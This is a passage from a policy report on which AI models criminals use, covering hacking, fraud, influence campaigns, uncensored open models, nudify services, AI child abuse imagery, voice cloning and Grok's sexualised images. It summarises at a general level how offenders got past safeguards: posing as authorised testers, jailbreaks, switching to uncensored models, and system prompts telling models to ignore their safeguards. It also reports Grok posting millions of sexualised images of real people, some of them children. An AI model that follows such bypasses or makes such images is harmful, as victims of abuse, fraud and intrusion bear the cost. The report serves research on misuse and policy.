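Google found little sign that offenders avoid this monitoring by building their own models. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) for February concluded that they "struggle to develop custom models" and rely on mature ones such as Gemini. Its main example is Xanthorox, a criminal service that advertised a private, self-hosted AI for writing malware and phishing messages. Google found that Xanthorox ran on several commercial AI products, including Gemini, connected by open-source software. Google then disabled the accounts.

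This finding is limited because offenders who can't build a model may still be able to download one, which is much easier. Google's evidence is mainly a reason to doubt criminal sellers who claim to have an independent model.

Criminals can also use stolen access to avoid paying for a model or being identified. The hacktivist in Anthropic's report ran his whole month-long campaign on other people's API keys, the codes that let software use a paid AI service. ShinyHunters affiliates switched to their victims' keys during break-ins. A stolen key can make even an expensive model free to the thief, which complicates the idea that criminals choose small models to save money.

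Some offenders want the best model. The Russian-speaking criminal who attacked AI companies was trying to reach an unreleased version of Claude. He attacked about 30 companies in four days and tried more than a dozen routes, all of which failed. Another group sold cheap access to "Claude" but secretly sent customers' requests to a different model and stole their login details. Buyers may therefore be wrong about which model they are using, and so may researchers who rely on what buyers say.

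Other attackers use whatever model they can find. In summer 2026, the security company Symantec set up a decoy that looked like an unprotected AI model. *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims' expense* (Markovic, 2026) reports that attackers sent it complete instructions for scanning the internet, stealing data and installing software that mines cryptocurrency. Their tool could work through a company's paid account or an open model on a badly protected server. The decoy captured the instructions without carrying them out, so it doesn't show how well the attack would have worked with a weak model.

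Cisco's security research group, Talos, found a clearer case of someone changing models to avoid a refusal. A Spanish-speaking attacker had set up an AI agent to look for weaknesses in small apps inside the messaging service Telegram, so that he could reach users' cryptocurrency. When the first model refused, he switched to an uncensored one, which complied. In at least one app, the agent copied a database with more than 1,300 users and several hundred wallet records, and prepared a withdrawal. Talos didn't name either model.

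Talos recovered offenders' logs from computers running tools such as Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and Gemini, and found that simply claiming to have permission was often enough to get a model to comply. Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026) described the models as mostly closed. This is partly because Talos was looking for the logs that cloud-based AI tools leave behind, but it also suggests that hosted models' refusals gave many offenders little reason to switch away from them.

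Skill also made a large difference. Talos found that novices could build tools that technically worked but had trouble improving them, while experts built effective systems. A French-speaking operator of intermediate skill used AI to turn public research on a known software flaw into a system for stealing passwords and keys. His list had 9,180 targets, and the files Talos recovered contained information from 54 of them. Talos didn't identify the model.

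The model is also unknown in two of the more worrying cases of 2026. In May, Google reported that criminals had found a previously unknown flaw in a popular administration tool and were planning to use it on a large scale. Based on the style of the code, Google had high confidence that an AI model had helped, but it didn't think the model was Gemini. Google worked with the tool's maker and may have prevented the attack. In July, the security company Sysdig described a database extortion operation called JADEPUFFER. Sysdig judged that AI was driving the operation because it adapted to failures as they happened. According to Transmit Security's *Which Open-Source AI Models Are Cybercriminals Most Likely to Use?*, Sysdig couldn't identify the model either.

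### Fraud

OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (February 2026) describes two scams that very likely originated in Cambodia. The first targeted Indonesian men with adverts for a fake dating service. A chatbot posing as a receptionist greeted them, and human workers then used ChatGPT to write and translate messages pressing the men to pay for a series of "missions". OpenAI thought the scam was likely defrauding hundreds of people a month. The scammers' messages suggested they were taking in thousands of dollars a day, but OpenAI couldn't verify this.

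The second scam targeted people who had already lost money to fraud. Its operators posed as lawyers and as the FBI's internet crime centre, and asked for fees to recover the losses. They used ChatGPT mostly to translate messages and to write in the style of an American lawyer, but also to make fake bar association cards. Some victims may have lost thousands of dollars each, but this estimate is also based on what the scammers typed.

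OpenAI says these offenders used ChatGPT and its API but doesn't name the model version. Nothing they did seems to need a frontier model. If the model was above a compute threshold, both scams would fall into the scope gap.

The model's abilities mattered even less in a campaign that began in December 2025. Attackers got chatbots, including ChatGPT, Copilot, DeepSeek, Gemini and Grok, to produce fake instructions for fixing common computer problems. They then published the conversations through the chatbots' sharing features and bought adverts linking to them. Victims who followed the instructions installed software that stole their passwords and cryptocurrency details. Google's February report says the attackers were exploiting people's trust in the AI companies' websites. A less capable chatbot on an equally trusted site would have worked about as well.

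The same report describes COINBAIT, a phishing kit from November 2025 that imitated a large cryptocurrency exchange. Its makers probably built it with Lovable, a commercial service that makes websites from written descriptions. In cases like this, investigators may be able to identify the service without learning which model it used.

### Influence campaigns

The strongest hint that open-weight models are being used on a large scale comes from China, although OpenAI couldn't confirm it. In October 2025, a ChatGPT user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked for help planning a campaign against Sanae Takaichi, who soon became Japan's prime minister. ChatGPT refused, but later that month the user asked it to edit a progress report on what was clearly the same campaign, which had apparently gone ahead without ChatGPT's help.

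Other reports that the user uploaded described a much larger effort, with 300 operators in one province and teams elsewhere. They claimed that the province's teams had experimented with two open-weight models, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2.5, on their own computers. OpenAI could show that the campaign went ahead despite ChatGPT's refusal, but not that a Chinese open model did the work instead, and the operation also had plenty of people who could write posts. The posts that OpenAI found had little effect, and none of the YouTube videos reached 10 views.

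OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes two other Chinese campaigns that used ChatGPT even though open Chinese models were available. One posted complaints about data centres raising Americans' electricity bills, and the other criticised American tariffs and technology policy. Both groups used VPNs to reach ChatGPT, which OpenAI doesn't offer in China. OpenAI didn't know why they preferred it to a Chinese model. Neither campaign attracted much genuine engagement.

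Many operations use more than one model. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) concluded from two years of cases that offenders usually combine AI with ordinary tools such as websites and social media accounts, and may use different models at different stages. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) had already noted the increasing use of several models. For example, one group of Chinese-language accounts used ChatGPT to research and refine an automated phishing system that they wanted to run on DeepSeek. Axios' *Foreign adversaries are using multiple AI tools to power hacks* (2025) described the usual pattern as planning with ChatGPT and carrying out the plan with other models.

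This division of labour makes it hard to attribute an operation to one model. A provider may see only the planning, or only the editing of reports afterward. If the offender uses a private copy of an open model for the most harmful step, the provider's account can be accurate and still omit that model.

A Russian case suggests that the choice of model often has little to do with an influence campaign's reach. A user linked to Rybar, a pro-Russian media network, had ChatGPT write seven posts from a single prompt, and OpenAI found six of them on X. The most viewed post had more than 150,000 views and came from an account with over 600,000 followers, while the least viewed had 57 and came from an account with 827. The same model wrote both, so the size of the audience probably explains most of the difference.

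Anthropic's influence cases fit this pattern. A French advertising company used Claude to write and rewrite articles for about 70 fake news sites. It published at least 8,913 articles in around 20 languages, but most attracted little attention. In the Central African Republic, a Russian-speaking operator used Claude to prepare pro-Russian material for a radio station and local news outlets. That operation reached a real audience because it had a station to broadcast its material. Claude refused to help name individuals as militants, and the operator attributed the claims to anonymous sources instead.

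### The cases by type of model

The table counts the 25 cases described above, leaving out PromptLock, HONESTCUE and Symantec's decoy. These cases are not a random sample, because companies choose which cases to publish and researchers find only the attackers who leave traces. Each case counts once, whether it was a break-in that exposed millions of records or a campaign that almost nobody saw.

| Type of model | Cases | Which cases |
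|---|---|---|
| Hosted, at or near the frontier when used | 2 | Chinese espionage through Claude; the attacker with Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2-codex |
| Hosted, small and behind the frontier | 1 | PROMPTSPY |
| Hosted, exact model not published | 14 | Anthropic's five hacking and two influence cases; two Cambodian scams; Rybar; two Chinese campaigns about US policy; Xanthorox; fake computer instructions |
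| Open-weight | 1 | LAMEHUG |
| More than one model, with an open-weight or uncensored model used, planned or claimed | 3 | Campaign against Takaichi; phishing system planned for DeepSeek; Telegram app thefts |
| Not identified | 4 | Criminals' unknown software flaw; JADEPUFFER; French-speaking password thief; COINBAIT |

Hosted models alone account for 17 of the 25 cases, but only three of those can be placed relative to the frontier, so the group could contain many cases of cheap models or very few. Claude Haiku and Claude Opus both appear as "Claude" in case summaries, and ChatGPT has offered models of very different sizes under one name.

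The missing details also make it hard to say how many offenders used a model below a compute threshold. LAMEHUG is the only case here with an identified model, confirmed use and an estimated training compute clearly below 10^25 FLOP. Providers could settle the question for many of the other cases by publishing the model version, which they can presumably find in their own records.

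## What do crime forums and model-hosting sites show?

AI companies supplied most of the cases in the previous section, and each company sees misuse only on its own service. Researchers have also studied forums where offenders talk to each other, sites where people share open-weight models, and unprotected servers that run those models. Offenders on the forums mostly discuss mainstream hosted products such as ChatGPT and Claude. The sharing sites and servers hold thousands of open-weight models, many of which will comply with harmful requests, but there is much less evidence of how often criminals use them.

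### What offenders discuss on crime forums

The Cambridge Cybercrime Centre's CrimeBB archive holds more than 100 million posts from over 15 years of discussion on cybercrime forums and chat channels. Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026) used it in *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* to study how offenders have taken up AI. They searched for terms such as "LLM", "GPT" and "Claude" and found 97,895 relevant threads from November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, to December 10, 2025.

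The researchers read 3,203 of these threads closely. They chose 300 at random and another 300 to cover the range of topics, and a language model identified the other 2,603 as about AI-assisted coding. Other uses were far more common than coding in the random sample, so the coding threads alone would have been misleading. One of the researchers also read more than 20,000 further discussions.

Until late 2024, sellers on most of the major forums advertised "Dark AI" chatbots, which they claimed to have built for crime. Many users asked for free access or speculated about the future of hacking, but the researchers found no significant evidence of anyone succeeding with these tools. Users complained that they couldn't get working code without a lot of expert help. The apparent developers of one well-known service admitted that it ran on an open-weight model with 6 billion parameters and that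 people could get the same results from ChatGPT. A model that small would have to be trained on about 280 trillion tokens to reach the European threshold of 10^25 FLOP. The threshold therefore clearly missed this service, though the service apparently wasn't very harmful.

Interest then moved to jailbreaking mainstream chatbots, or wording requests so that a model ignores its refusal training. This worked well at first, but from late 2024 users complained that jailbreaks were hard to find and usually stopped working within a week. Many reported that DeepSeek's models refused less often than American ones. Some ran open-weight models on their own computers, where a jailbreak keeps working because nobody updates the model, but these models were slow, needed expensive hardware and were generally far less useful.

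AI made the most difference to schemes that were already highly automated and earned very little per item. Forum users filled websites with generated text to earn advertising money, ran social media bots, sold quickly written e-books and automated parts of romance scams. They reported much less benefit for hacking. Most hackers on these forums already rely on ready-made scripts, so a novice has little use for a chatbot that writes new ones. Skilled users saved time on ordinary programming, but a mainstream chatbot will usually help with that without a jailbreak.

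The researchers later extended their sample to 175,290 threads, running to July 10, 2026, and read 575 of them. From January 2026, Claude became a common coding tool on the forums, as it did in the legitimate software industry. People still used it mainly for generic programming, and newcomers still complained that they couldn't get anything useful out of it. Jailbreaks had become more elaborate, and one user described using a cheap hosted model to get a more capable one to comply.

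Hughes and colleagues conclude that AI has caused little technical disruption to cybercrime, and that safeguards are helping to keep novices from using it on a large scale. They also point to people who charged per picture for AI-made nude images of women in 2023. Customers would have had little reason to pay if chatbots had made such images on request.

The evidence about safeguards is good but indirect, because it consists largely of complaints. Someone with a working jailbreak has a reason to keep quiet, since publicity helps the AI company block it. The researchers answer that a working method would probably have led to a visible trade in tools and guides, as earlier criminal innovations did. This argument is reasonable for open forums but weaker for closed groups and organised gangs, which the archive doesn't cover. The Cambodian scam operations that OpenAI described, for example, would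 probably never have appeared in the archive.

These findings also partly conflict with the attackers' logs in the previous section, where claiming to be an authorised security tester was often enough to get past safeguards. This may be because safeguards work better against obviously criminal requests than against requests that a legitimate professional might also make. Novices may be more likely to make obviously criminal requests, and to give up when a model refuses.

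### Counting uncensored models

Hugging Face hosted about 700,000 language models by June 2024. Installing them all on one computer, at ten minutes each, would take more than 13 years, before any testing. Lin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Consiglieres in the Shadow*, therefore inferred which models were uncensored from how they were related to other models and to training data.

They collected 17,104 models, mostly by searching for terms such as "uncensored", and 1,309 related datasets. As known examples, they used 1,218 models labeled "uncensored" and 1,218 whose developers said they had safety-trained them. They also sorted 171 of the datasets by hand, according to whether they contained harmful material or had their refusals removed.

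The next step was to link the models and datasets into a network. A link could mean that someone had fine-tuned one model from another, merged two models, compressed a model to save memory, or trained a model on a dataset. If a developer fine-tunes an uncensored model on a collection of harmful answers, the new model is very probably uncensored too, even if the developer doesn't mention it.

A neural network learned to make this kind of inference from the known examples. It starts with a list of numbers, h, for each model or dataset, based mainly on its description. It then calculates a new list for each item v from the lists of its neighbours u:

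h′(v) = Σ α(v,u) × W × h(u)

The sum covers all the neighbours. W is a grid of numbers that the network adjusts during training, and α(v,u) is the weight that neighbour u receives. The network uses the new list to calculate the probability that a model is uncensored. It labelled 11,598 models as uncensored.

The researchers tested the network on some of the known examples, which they had held back. About 99 percent of the models it labelled uncensored already had that label, and it found about 99 percent of the models known to have it. But the known labels came largely from developers' descriptions, so this test mostly measures agreement with those descriptions.

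The researchers also tested 84 of the uncensored models with 55 harmful prompts. These models answered 69 percent of the prompts without refusing, compared with 23 percent for 22 models with safety training. The uncensored models complied with 89 percent of the prompts about malware and 79 percent of those about fraud.

Lin and colleagues counted all 84 as confirmed, even though the models still refused about 31 percent of the prompts on average. The researchers picked 12 models made by each of four methods and then added the models from which those had come, so the 84 were not a simple random sample. Compression accounted for 75 percent of the full list but only 12 of the 48 models picked first. The check is good evidence that the approach works for several kinds of model, but it doesn't give a reliable error rate for all 11,598.

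The definition of "uncensored" is also very broad, covering any model without proper safeguards. It includes base models, which have been through the main training run but haven't been trained to refuse harmful requests. Mistral AI's base model Mistral-7B was the most downloaded model on the list, with almost 20 million downloads. Companies and researchers commonly build their own models from base models.

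The average of 15,461 downloads per model implies about 179 million downloads in total. The ten most popular models account for almost half of these, and several of the ten are general-purpose base models. A single user or program can download the same model many times. The download figures are therefore a much better measure of the popularity of open models than of misuse.

10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) uses a narrower definition, which covers only models whose safeguards somebody deliberately removed. The company searched Hugging Face for models published between January 2024 and early March 2026 and found 12,182, made up of 3,471 originals, 547 merged models and 8,164 compressed copies. Without compressed copies, its count falls to 4,018 and Lin and colleagues' count falls to 2,951. 10a Labs also summarises a 2025 count by Sokhansanj, which found 8,608 uncensored models.

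The 10a Labs numbers are approximate because a language model sorted the search results and nobody checked its accuracy against human judgments. Developers published about 89 new originals a month until late 2025, when a free tool reduced a fairly technical job to a single command. The rate then rose to about 338 a month, an increase large enough that some misclassification probably doesn't matter much.

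Most of these models are probably far below the compute thresholds. About 41 percent of the entries have between 3 and 8 billion parameters, making them no larger than the small Llama, and removing a model's refusals adds very little training compute.

### What people build with uncensored models

Lin and colleagues started with 853 web applications that advertised uncensored services, and narrowed these to 188 that seemed to offer uncensored text. They could identify the underlying models for only 65, using settings pages, user discussions and network traffic. Fifty-two of those 65 offered at least one model from the uncensored list.

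Sexual role-play was the most common service, offered by 37 of the 52 applications. Ten offered help with hacking or malicious code, and eight offered sexual storytelling. The researchers classify all of these services as malicious, although sexual fiction about adults is legal in many countries. But one role-play service with over 14,000 active users had reportedly hosted prompts involving child sexual abuse.

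That service ran two uncensored open models under its own names, but subscribers to its more expensive plans could also use stronger models such as GPT-4o. About 71 percent of the 52 applications offered closed models or open models with safety training alongside uncensored ones. So an application can appear in a count of services built on uncensored models even if many of its customers use other models.

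The two studies also searched a large code-sharing site for applications that use uncensored models. Lin and colleagues found 229 and considered 14 of them, or 6 percent, to be designed for malicious services. 10a Labs found 1,643 and classed 411, or 25 percent, as explicitly malicious. Part of the difference may be real, because developers were publishing many more of these applications by late 2025, but the studies also classified applications differently. In the first study, two people reviewed each application, and all 14 they considered malicious offered role-play or storytelling with adult or offensive content, including one that imitated Hitler. 10a Labs again used a language model, and its malicious category included tools for hacking, fraud and malware.

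Neither study shows how many people used these applications to commit a crime. Users give "stars" to projects they like or want to find again. The 1,643 applications had about 11,600 stars in total, or about seven each, so most of them probably have few users.

The most direct evidence of criminal interest comes from underground forums. Lin and colleagues searched 16,106 listings on three forums for the names of uncensored models and found 32 relevant ones, or 0.2 percent. Twenty advertised applications, and in the other 12, experienced users explained how to build a private alternative to the criminal chatbots on sale. The search would have missed sellers who hid which model they used, so the true number may be higher. Even so, 32 listings fit the limited interest that Hughes and colleagues found better than they fit a flourishing criminal market.

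### Open models on unprotected servers

Many people run open models with Ollama, a free program that normally makes a model available only on the owner's computer. Changing one setting can open it to anyone on the internet, without a password. Strangers can then use the model while the owner pays for the electricity.

For *Silent Brothers*, the security company SentinelOne searched for such servers with Censys, which scans the internet for exposed systems. Over 293 days, they found 175,108 servers in 130 countries. Nearly half advertised that their models could use tools, for example to run code or connect to other software. The most common models had between 8 and 14 billion parameters, so they would be well below 10^25 FLOP.

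The researchers also looked at system prompts, the standing instructions for how a model should behave. They could see these for roughly a quarter of the models and judged that 7.5 percent of the visible prompts could enable harm, according to a Reuters story republished by Carrier Management (2026). The possible harms included hacking, scams, harassment and, in some cases, child sexual abuse material.

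This is about 2 percent of all the models they observed, although some of the hidden prompts may be harmful too. SentinelOne also found at least 201 servers, about 0.1 percent of the total, with standard "uncensored" prompts instructing the model to ignore its safeguards. Both figures describe how owners had set up their models, not how many people used the models to cause harm or whether those people were the owners or strangers.

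The total of 175,108 also overstates the network's size at any one time. Xu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Ollama in the Wild*, scanned for the same kind of server almost every day from February 2025 to February 2026. They found 152,137 internet addresses over the year but an average of only 13,254 on a given day. Half of the addresses appeared on five days or fewer. Because a server's address can change, the yearly total may include some servers more than once.

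Many of the models would be little use to a criminal. The most common one in Xu and colleagues' data had 135 million parameters, about a sixtieth as many as the small Llama. By January 2026, it was on about 6,400 servers a day. A model of that size can produce simple text, but it would do poorly on the long hacking tasks in the previous section.

Elzer, Johansen and Vasilomanolakis (2026), in *OllamaDrama*, set up four decoys that imitated Ollama to find out what strangers do with exposed servers. In 84 days during the summer of 2026, the decoys received 290,887 requests from 2,793 addresses, including 63,690 from a single address. Most of the traffic came from automated programs that looked for servers and listed their models. Some visitors also tried to install cryptocurrency-mining software, extract information or overload the system.

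The decoys gave simple scripted answers instead of running a real model, so someone who wanted a phishing email would have got nothing useful and might have left. Elzer and colleagues' study is therefore better evidence that people search for these servers than of what they would do with a working model. Symantec's decoy, described earlier, received detailed attack instructions, so at least some attackers want to use other people's models for hacking.

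### Why the forums and the hosting sites point to different models

These findings could both be right, because some researchers started with offenders and others with uncensored models. Suppose that 1,000 offenders use AI, 900 of them through ChatGPT and 100 through uncensored open models. Researchers who study the offenders will find that 90 percent use a mainstream product, while those who start with uncensored models and look for their users will mostly find the other 100, along with thousands of models that no offender uses.

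Hughes and colleagues started with people who discuss crime, so they could in principle have found any kind of model. Lin and colleagues and 10a Labs both started with open models, so their counts, like the server scans, could not have included a fraudster who used only ChatGPT. Hughes and colleagues' forum study is therefore the better guide to which models offenders prefer, at least on open forums.

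The forum study may somewhat understate the use of open models. The researchers tracked mentions of mainstream AI products over time using the names Claude, Codex, Gemini, Grok, ChatGPT and Perplexity, all hosted products. They didn't do the same for open models such as Llama and Qwen, so their conclusion that offenders prefer mainstream products depends mainly on the threads they read. Offenders who run a model at home may also leave less of a trace, because they have no need to ask on a forum about banned accounts or new jailbreaks.

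The studies also cover different activities. Much of the AI use on the forums involves ordinary programming and writing, which mainstream products do well and seldom refuse. Sexual role-play was the most common service among the applications Lin and colleagues studied, and safety training is a greater obstacle to it. In their tests, models with safety training complied with 15 percent of prompts about adult content, the lowest rate among the 11 categories. People who want this material have a stronger reason to use an uncensored model, even if it is less capable.

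Offenders who prefer mainstream products don't necessarily prefer frontier models, since a name like ChatGPT covers both small and large models. Forum users actively trade premium accounts, which suggests that some offenders want more than the free versions offer. But many buyers wanted higher usage limits, so their purchases don't show that they needed a more capable model.

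## Which models are behind sexual deepfakes and cloned voices?

The case against frontier thresholds is strongest for fake sexual images. Training the image generators that can make them usually took far too little compute to reach any threshold, and offenders who make sexual images of children prefer open-weight models. But the largest burst of sexualised images that researchers have measured came from Grok, a mainstream hosted product from a frontier developer. Small models can also produce convincing speech, but the figures most often quoted for losses from voice-clone fraud don't measure those losses.

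### Why image and voice generators need less compute

Image and voice generators can work well with fewer parameters and less training data than large language models because their tasks are narrower. A large language model learns facts, grammar, programming and some reasoning from trillions of tokens. An image generator mainly has to learn what things look like and how pictures relate to written descriptions, while a voice generator has to learn how text becomes speech and how voices differ.

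The first version of Stable Diffusion took about 8 × 10^22 FLOP to train, which is about 1/125 of the European threshold for systemic risk and 1/1,250 of the American threshold.

Voice generators can be smaller still. Suppose a model has 500 million parameters and learns from 100,000 hours of speech, with each second split into 50 tokens. That makes 1.8 × 10^10 tokens, and the usual formula gives:

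6 × (5 × 10^8) × (1.8 × 10^10) = 5.4 × 10^19 FLOP

Even if the developer trained on all the recordings ten times, the total would be 5.4 × 10^20 FLOP, or about 1/18,500 of the European threshold. It would also be far below 10^23 FLOP, where the EU's lighter duties usually begin. These numbers are illustrative, but a real voice model could be many times larger and still fall below both thresholds.

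The newest image and video generators are larger than Stable Diffusion, and their developers seldom publish training compute. Some may now have been trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, although Epoch AI's mid-2025 search found no image generator above that level. One of the best image generators can therefore still be far below a threshold designed around language models.

### From DeepNude to nudify services

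DeepNude, an app that became widely known in June 2019, turned a photo of a clothed woman into a fake nude. According to *Small models, big threats* (Puri, 2026), it was a variant of pix2pix. Academics had built pix2pix to turn one kind of picture into another, such as an aerial photo into a map.

DeepNude's training compute is unknown, but it was almost certainly tiny. A high-end graphics chip of the time performed about 10^13 operations per second, so a month of continuous training on one chip would use about 2.6 × 10^19 FLOP, less than 1/380,000 of the European threshold. The app's anonymous maker withdrew it within days of the first press reports, but people had already copied it. Puri writes that clones of the app still contribute to sexual extortion.

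Similar tools are now sold as "nudify" services, through websites and apps that require no technical skill. In August 2024, San Francisco's city attorney sued the operators of 16 popular nudify sites and said people had visited them more than 200 million times in six months. Those visits suggest a large audience, but they are a poor measure of harm because one person can visit many times and not every visitor makes an image.

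Customers of these services see only a page for uploading a photo, so they usually can't tell which model the service uses. It could be a model derived from DeepNude, an adapted open-weight image generator or a hosted model that the operator pays for. The first two would probably fall below every compute threshold. The third might not, but the operator could switch to another model without customers noticing.

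The evidence is better about the people involved, many of whom are teenagers. The Internet Watch Foundation's *Harm without limits* (2026) collects several cases and surveys. In Spain, 20 girls aged 11 to 17 came forward in 2023 as victims of nudify apps, and 11 boys were identified as having made or shared the images. In South Korea, a wave of sexual deepfakes in 2024 affected more than 200 schools, universities and military bodies, and more than 80 percent of those arrested were teenagers. In a British survey, 12 percent of 13- to 17-year-olds had seen people their age use AI to make sexual pictures or videos of others.

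The largest estimate comes from a study by UNICEF, the child protection network ECPAT and Interpol. It found that images of at least 1.2 million children in 11 countries had been turned into sexual deepfakes in the past year. In some of the countries, 1 child in 25 was affected. The study relies on what children disclosed, so it would miss victims who didn't know about the images or didn't want to discuss them.

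British children are also reporting more of these images. Under-18s can use Report Remove to get sexual images of themselves taken down. The service received 420 reports in the first half of 2026 in which the child believed the image was fake, compared with 397 in all of 2025, according to CADE's *Reports of fake sexual images involving children rise in the UK*. Some of these images may have been made with ordinary editing software, and greater awareness of the service could explain part of the increase.

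A teenager who wants to humiliate a classmate probably cares that a service is easy to find, costs little and doesn't refuse, not how many parameters its model has. Advertising makes these services easier to find. In *Sexualized images on X*, Marsh quotes a post on X that asks readers whether they have ever wanted to see a neighbour or a girl they know without clothes.

### AI-generated child sexual abuse material

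The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds child sexual abuse material online and works to have it removed, counted 6,310 illegal AI-generated images in the first half of 2026. That was 40 percent more than the 4,512 it found in all of 2025, according to *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%* (Pandey, 2026). Girls appeared in 98 percent of the images for which analysts recorded age and sex. Some images showed children under two, according to the foundation's *IWF urges EU action as more AI child sexual abuse images found*.

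The number of AI-generated videos has grown much faster. The foundation found 3,443 in 2025, up from 13 the year before. It placed 65 percent of them in the most severe category under UK law, compared with 43 percent of the other illegal videos it assessed that year.

The Internet Watch Foundation found 8,029 AI-generated images and videos of child sexual abuse in 2025, 14 percent more than in 2024, according to its *Charity urges for ‘zero tolerance’ of ‘dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse* (2026). This implies about 7,000 items in 2024, nearly all of them still images. The number of still images would then have fallen by about a third in 2025, even though the total rose, before rising sharply in 2026.

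These counts also depend on what analysts can find and recognise. Analysts label material as AI-generated only if its source or the data attached to the file indicates this, so they probably miss some of the most realistic images. They can't see material that offenders keep on their own devices or share through encrypted networks. The counts are strong evidence that the problem is large, but weaker evidence of how fast it is growing.

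The foundation calls open-source systems "the tool of choice" for offenders who generate this material, because they run on the offender's own computer with no moderation or monitoring. Offenders on dark web forums warn each other against hosted products such as Grok Imagine, xAI's image and video generator, because the company could keep records that identify them. Some forums ban users who try to use hosted products for this purpose.

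Offenders also adapt open models and share the results. In December 2025, analysts found 202 such models on one dark web forum, including some that imitated known victims. Adapting a model this way takes far too little compute to make someone a provider under the EU's rules.

This is the best evidence in the record that a group of offenders prefers open-weight models. But it comes from analysts' observations and offenders' discussions, and the foundation hasn't published a breakdown of images by model. Offenders on dark web forums may also take more care than others to avoid being traced, so people who use nudify apps may not share their preferences.

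Not all of this material comes from cheap, outdated models. The Internet Watch Foundation's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material (CSAM)* attributes many images to people using state-of-the-art models, powerful hardware and techniques that can take months to learn. This is consistent with offenders preferring open models, because the best open image generators are good enough to be worth that effort. But the word "commodity" then describes how offenders get these models better than it describes their quality.

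### Voice-clone fraud

Criminals can use a cloned voice to pose as a relative in trouble or a manager who needs an urgent payment. Small models can already produce convincing speech. In a 2024 experiment that Puri cites, people recognised fake audio from small open models only about 60 percent of the time. One of these models, MelGAN, has fewer than 10 million parameters, less than 1/800 as many as the small Llama.

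MelGAN performs only the last step of speech generation, turning a description of a sound into audio. The experiment therefore shows that a tiny model can make speech sound natural, but not that it can imitate a particular person from a short recording. A complete voice-cloning system needs other parts, which can also be small.

It is much harder to find out how much money people lose. The main figures measure different things:

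| Figure | What it measures | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|
| $2.9 billion in US losses in 2023 | FBI figure for all business email fraud | how much involved AI or a cloned voice |
| 25 percent of surveyed US adults | people who said they or someone they knew had experienced an AI voice scam, in a 2023 survey by McAfee | how many scams took place, or how much victims lost |
| about $25 million at the engineering company Arup | a confirmed loss from one fraud in 2024 | how common such frauds are |

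The FBI measured $2.9 billion in losses from business email fraud, which was a large problem long before voice cloning. In a typical case, a criminal impersonates a manager or supplier by email and asks for a payment. Some criminals may add a phone call with a cloned voice, but the FBI's total doesn't count these cases separately.

McAfee sells security software, so it benefits if people worry about scams. The survey question also makes the problem look more common than it is, because the victim and a dozen acquaintances can all answer yes about a single incident. If listeners recognise fake audio only slightly more often than they would by guessing, victims can't reliably tell a cloned voice from a human impersonator.

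In the Arup case, criminals used fake voices and images to impersonate staff on a video call, and an employee in Hong Kong transferred money. The fake video may have been as important as the voices. The loss is well established, but public accounts don't identify the model used.

Frontier AI thresholds probably miss voice cloning, because capable models can be so small. Puri also estimates that such a fraud could be run on ordinary consumer hardware. But none of these figures links a measured loss to a particular voice model.

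### Grok on X

Grok is the chatbot of xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, which also owns the social media platform X. Users could reply to someone's photo on X and ask Grok's account to alter it. Grok then posted the new image publicly.

In late December 2025, users began asking Grok to undress women and children in photos or put them in bikinis. Interest rose sharply on December 31, when Musk shared a Grok image of himself in a bikini. Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026), in *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, found that Grok posted more than 4.4 million images in the nine days from December 31 to January 8, about 14 times the 311,762 it posted in the nine days before.

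Three groups estimated how many of the images were sexualised. Conger and colleagues used one AI model to find images of women and another to identify sexual content, then checked a selection by hand. The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a non-profit that studies online abuse, estimated the total from a random sample. Bouchaud, in *Grok Unleashed*, examined a slightly earlier set of images for the research group AI Forensics.

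| Estimate by | Images examined | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Conger and colleagues | 525,000 from January 1 to 7 | at least 41 percent were sexualised images of women, or about 1.8 million of the 4.4 million |
| CCDH | 20,000 from December 29 to January 8 | about 65 percent were sexualised images of men, women or children, or about 3 million in total |
| Bouchaud | 20,000 from December 25 to January 1 | 53 percent showed people in minimal clothing, and 81 percent of those people appeared to be women |

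The estimates differ partly because the groups counted different things. CCDH included men and children, and treated a person in underwear or swimwear as sexualised. None of the estimates is a count of victims, because one person could appear in many images, and some users may have asked for pictures of themselves or of people who don't exist.

CCDH also found 101 sexualised images of children in its sample. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* reports that CCDH scaled this up to about 23,000 across 4.6 million images over 11 days. With only 101 images in the sample, the true number could be anywhere from about 19,000 to 28,000 by chance alone. Even the lower figure is several times the number of AI-generated images that the Internet Watch Foundation found in all of 2025. But CCDH's definition was broader than the legal one, so the foundation might not have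 counted many of these images as illegal.

Conger and colleagues compare the episode with Mr. Deepfakes, one of the largest forums for fake sexual images of real people. At its peak in 2023, the forum hosted 43,000 videos of 3,800 people. Grok produced over 40 times as many sexualised images in nine days as the forum had videos, but the totals aren't directly comparable because a sexually explicit video takes more work than a bikini picture and may do more harm.

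X responded on January 8 by limiting image generation through Grok's public account to paying users, and the number of images fell significantly. The following week, X said it would block requests for images of real people in revealing clothing. Grok then mostly ignored requests for bikinis but still produced images of women in leotards and one-piece swimsuits. The new limits didn't apply to Grok's separate app and website, where users could still make sexual images in private.

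Several governments acted within weeks. Ofcom, Britain's online safety regulator, opened a formal investigation into X on January 12 (Ofcom, 2026). The European Commission opened one on January 26 under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms (Bellissens, 2026). Indonesia, Malaysia and the Philippines temporarily banned Grok (Reuters, 2026). The British and European investigations concern X's duties as a platform, so they don't depend on how much compute Grok took to train.

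In June, IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) reported that such images were still on the service after the first restrictions. The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026) cites Reuters findings that Grok still made sexualised images of people even when users said the subjects hadn't consented. As of October 14, Ofcom had moved on to deciding whether X had broken the law, but hadn't announced a decision.

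### Product design and the two gaps

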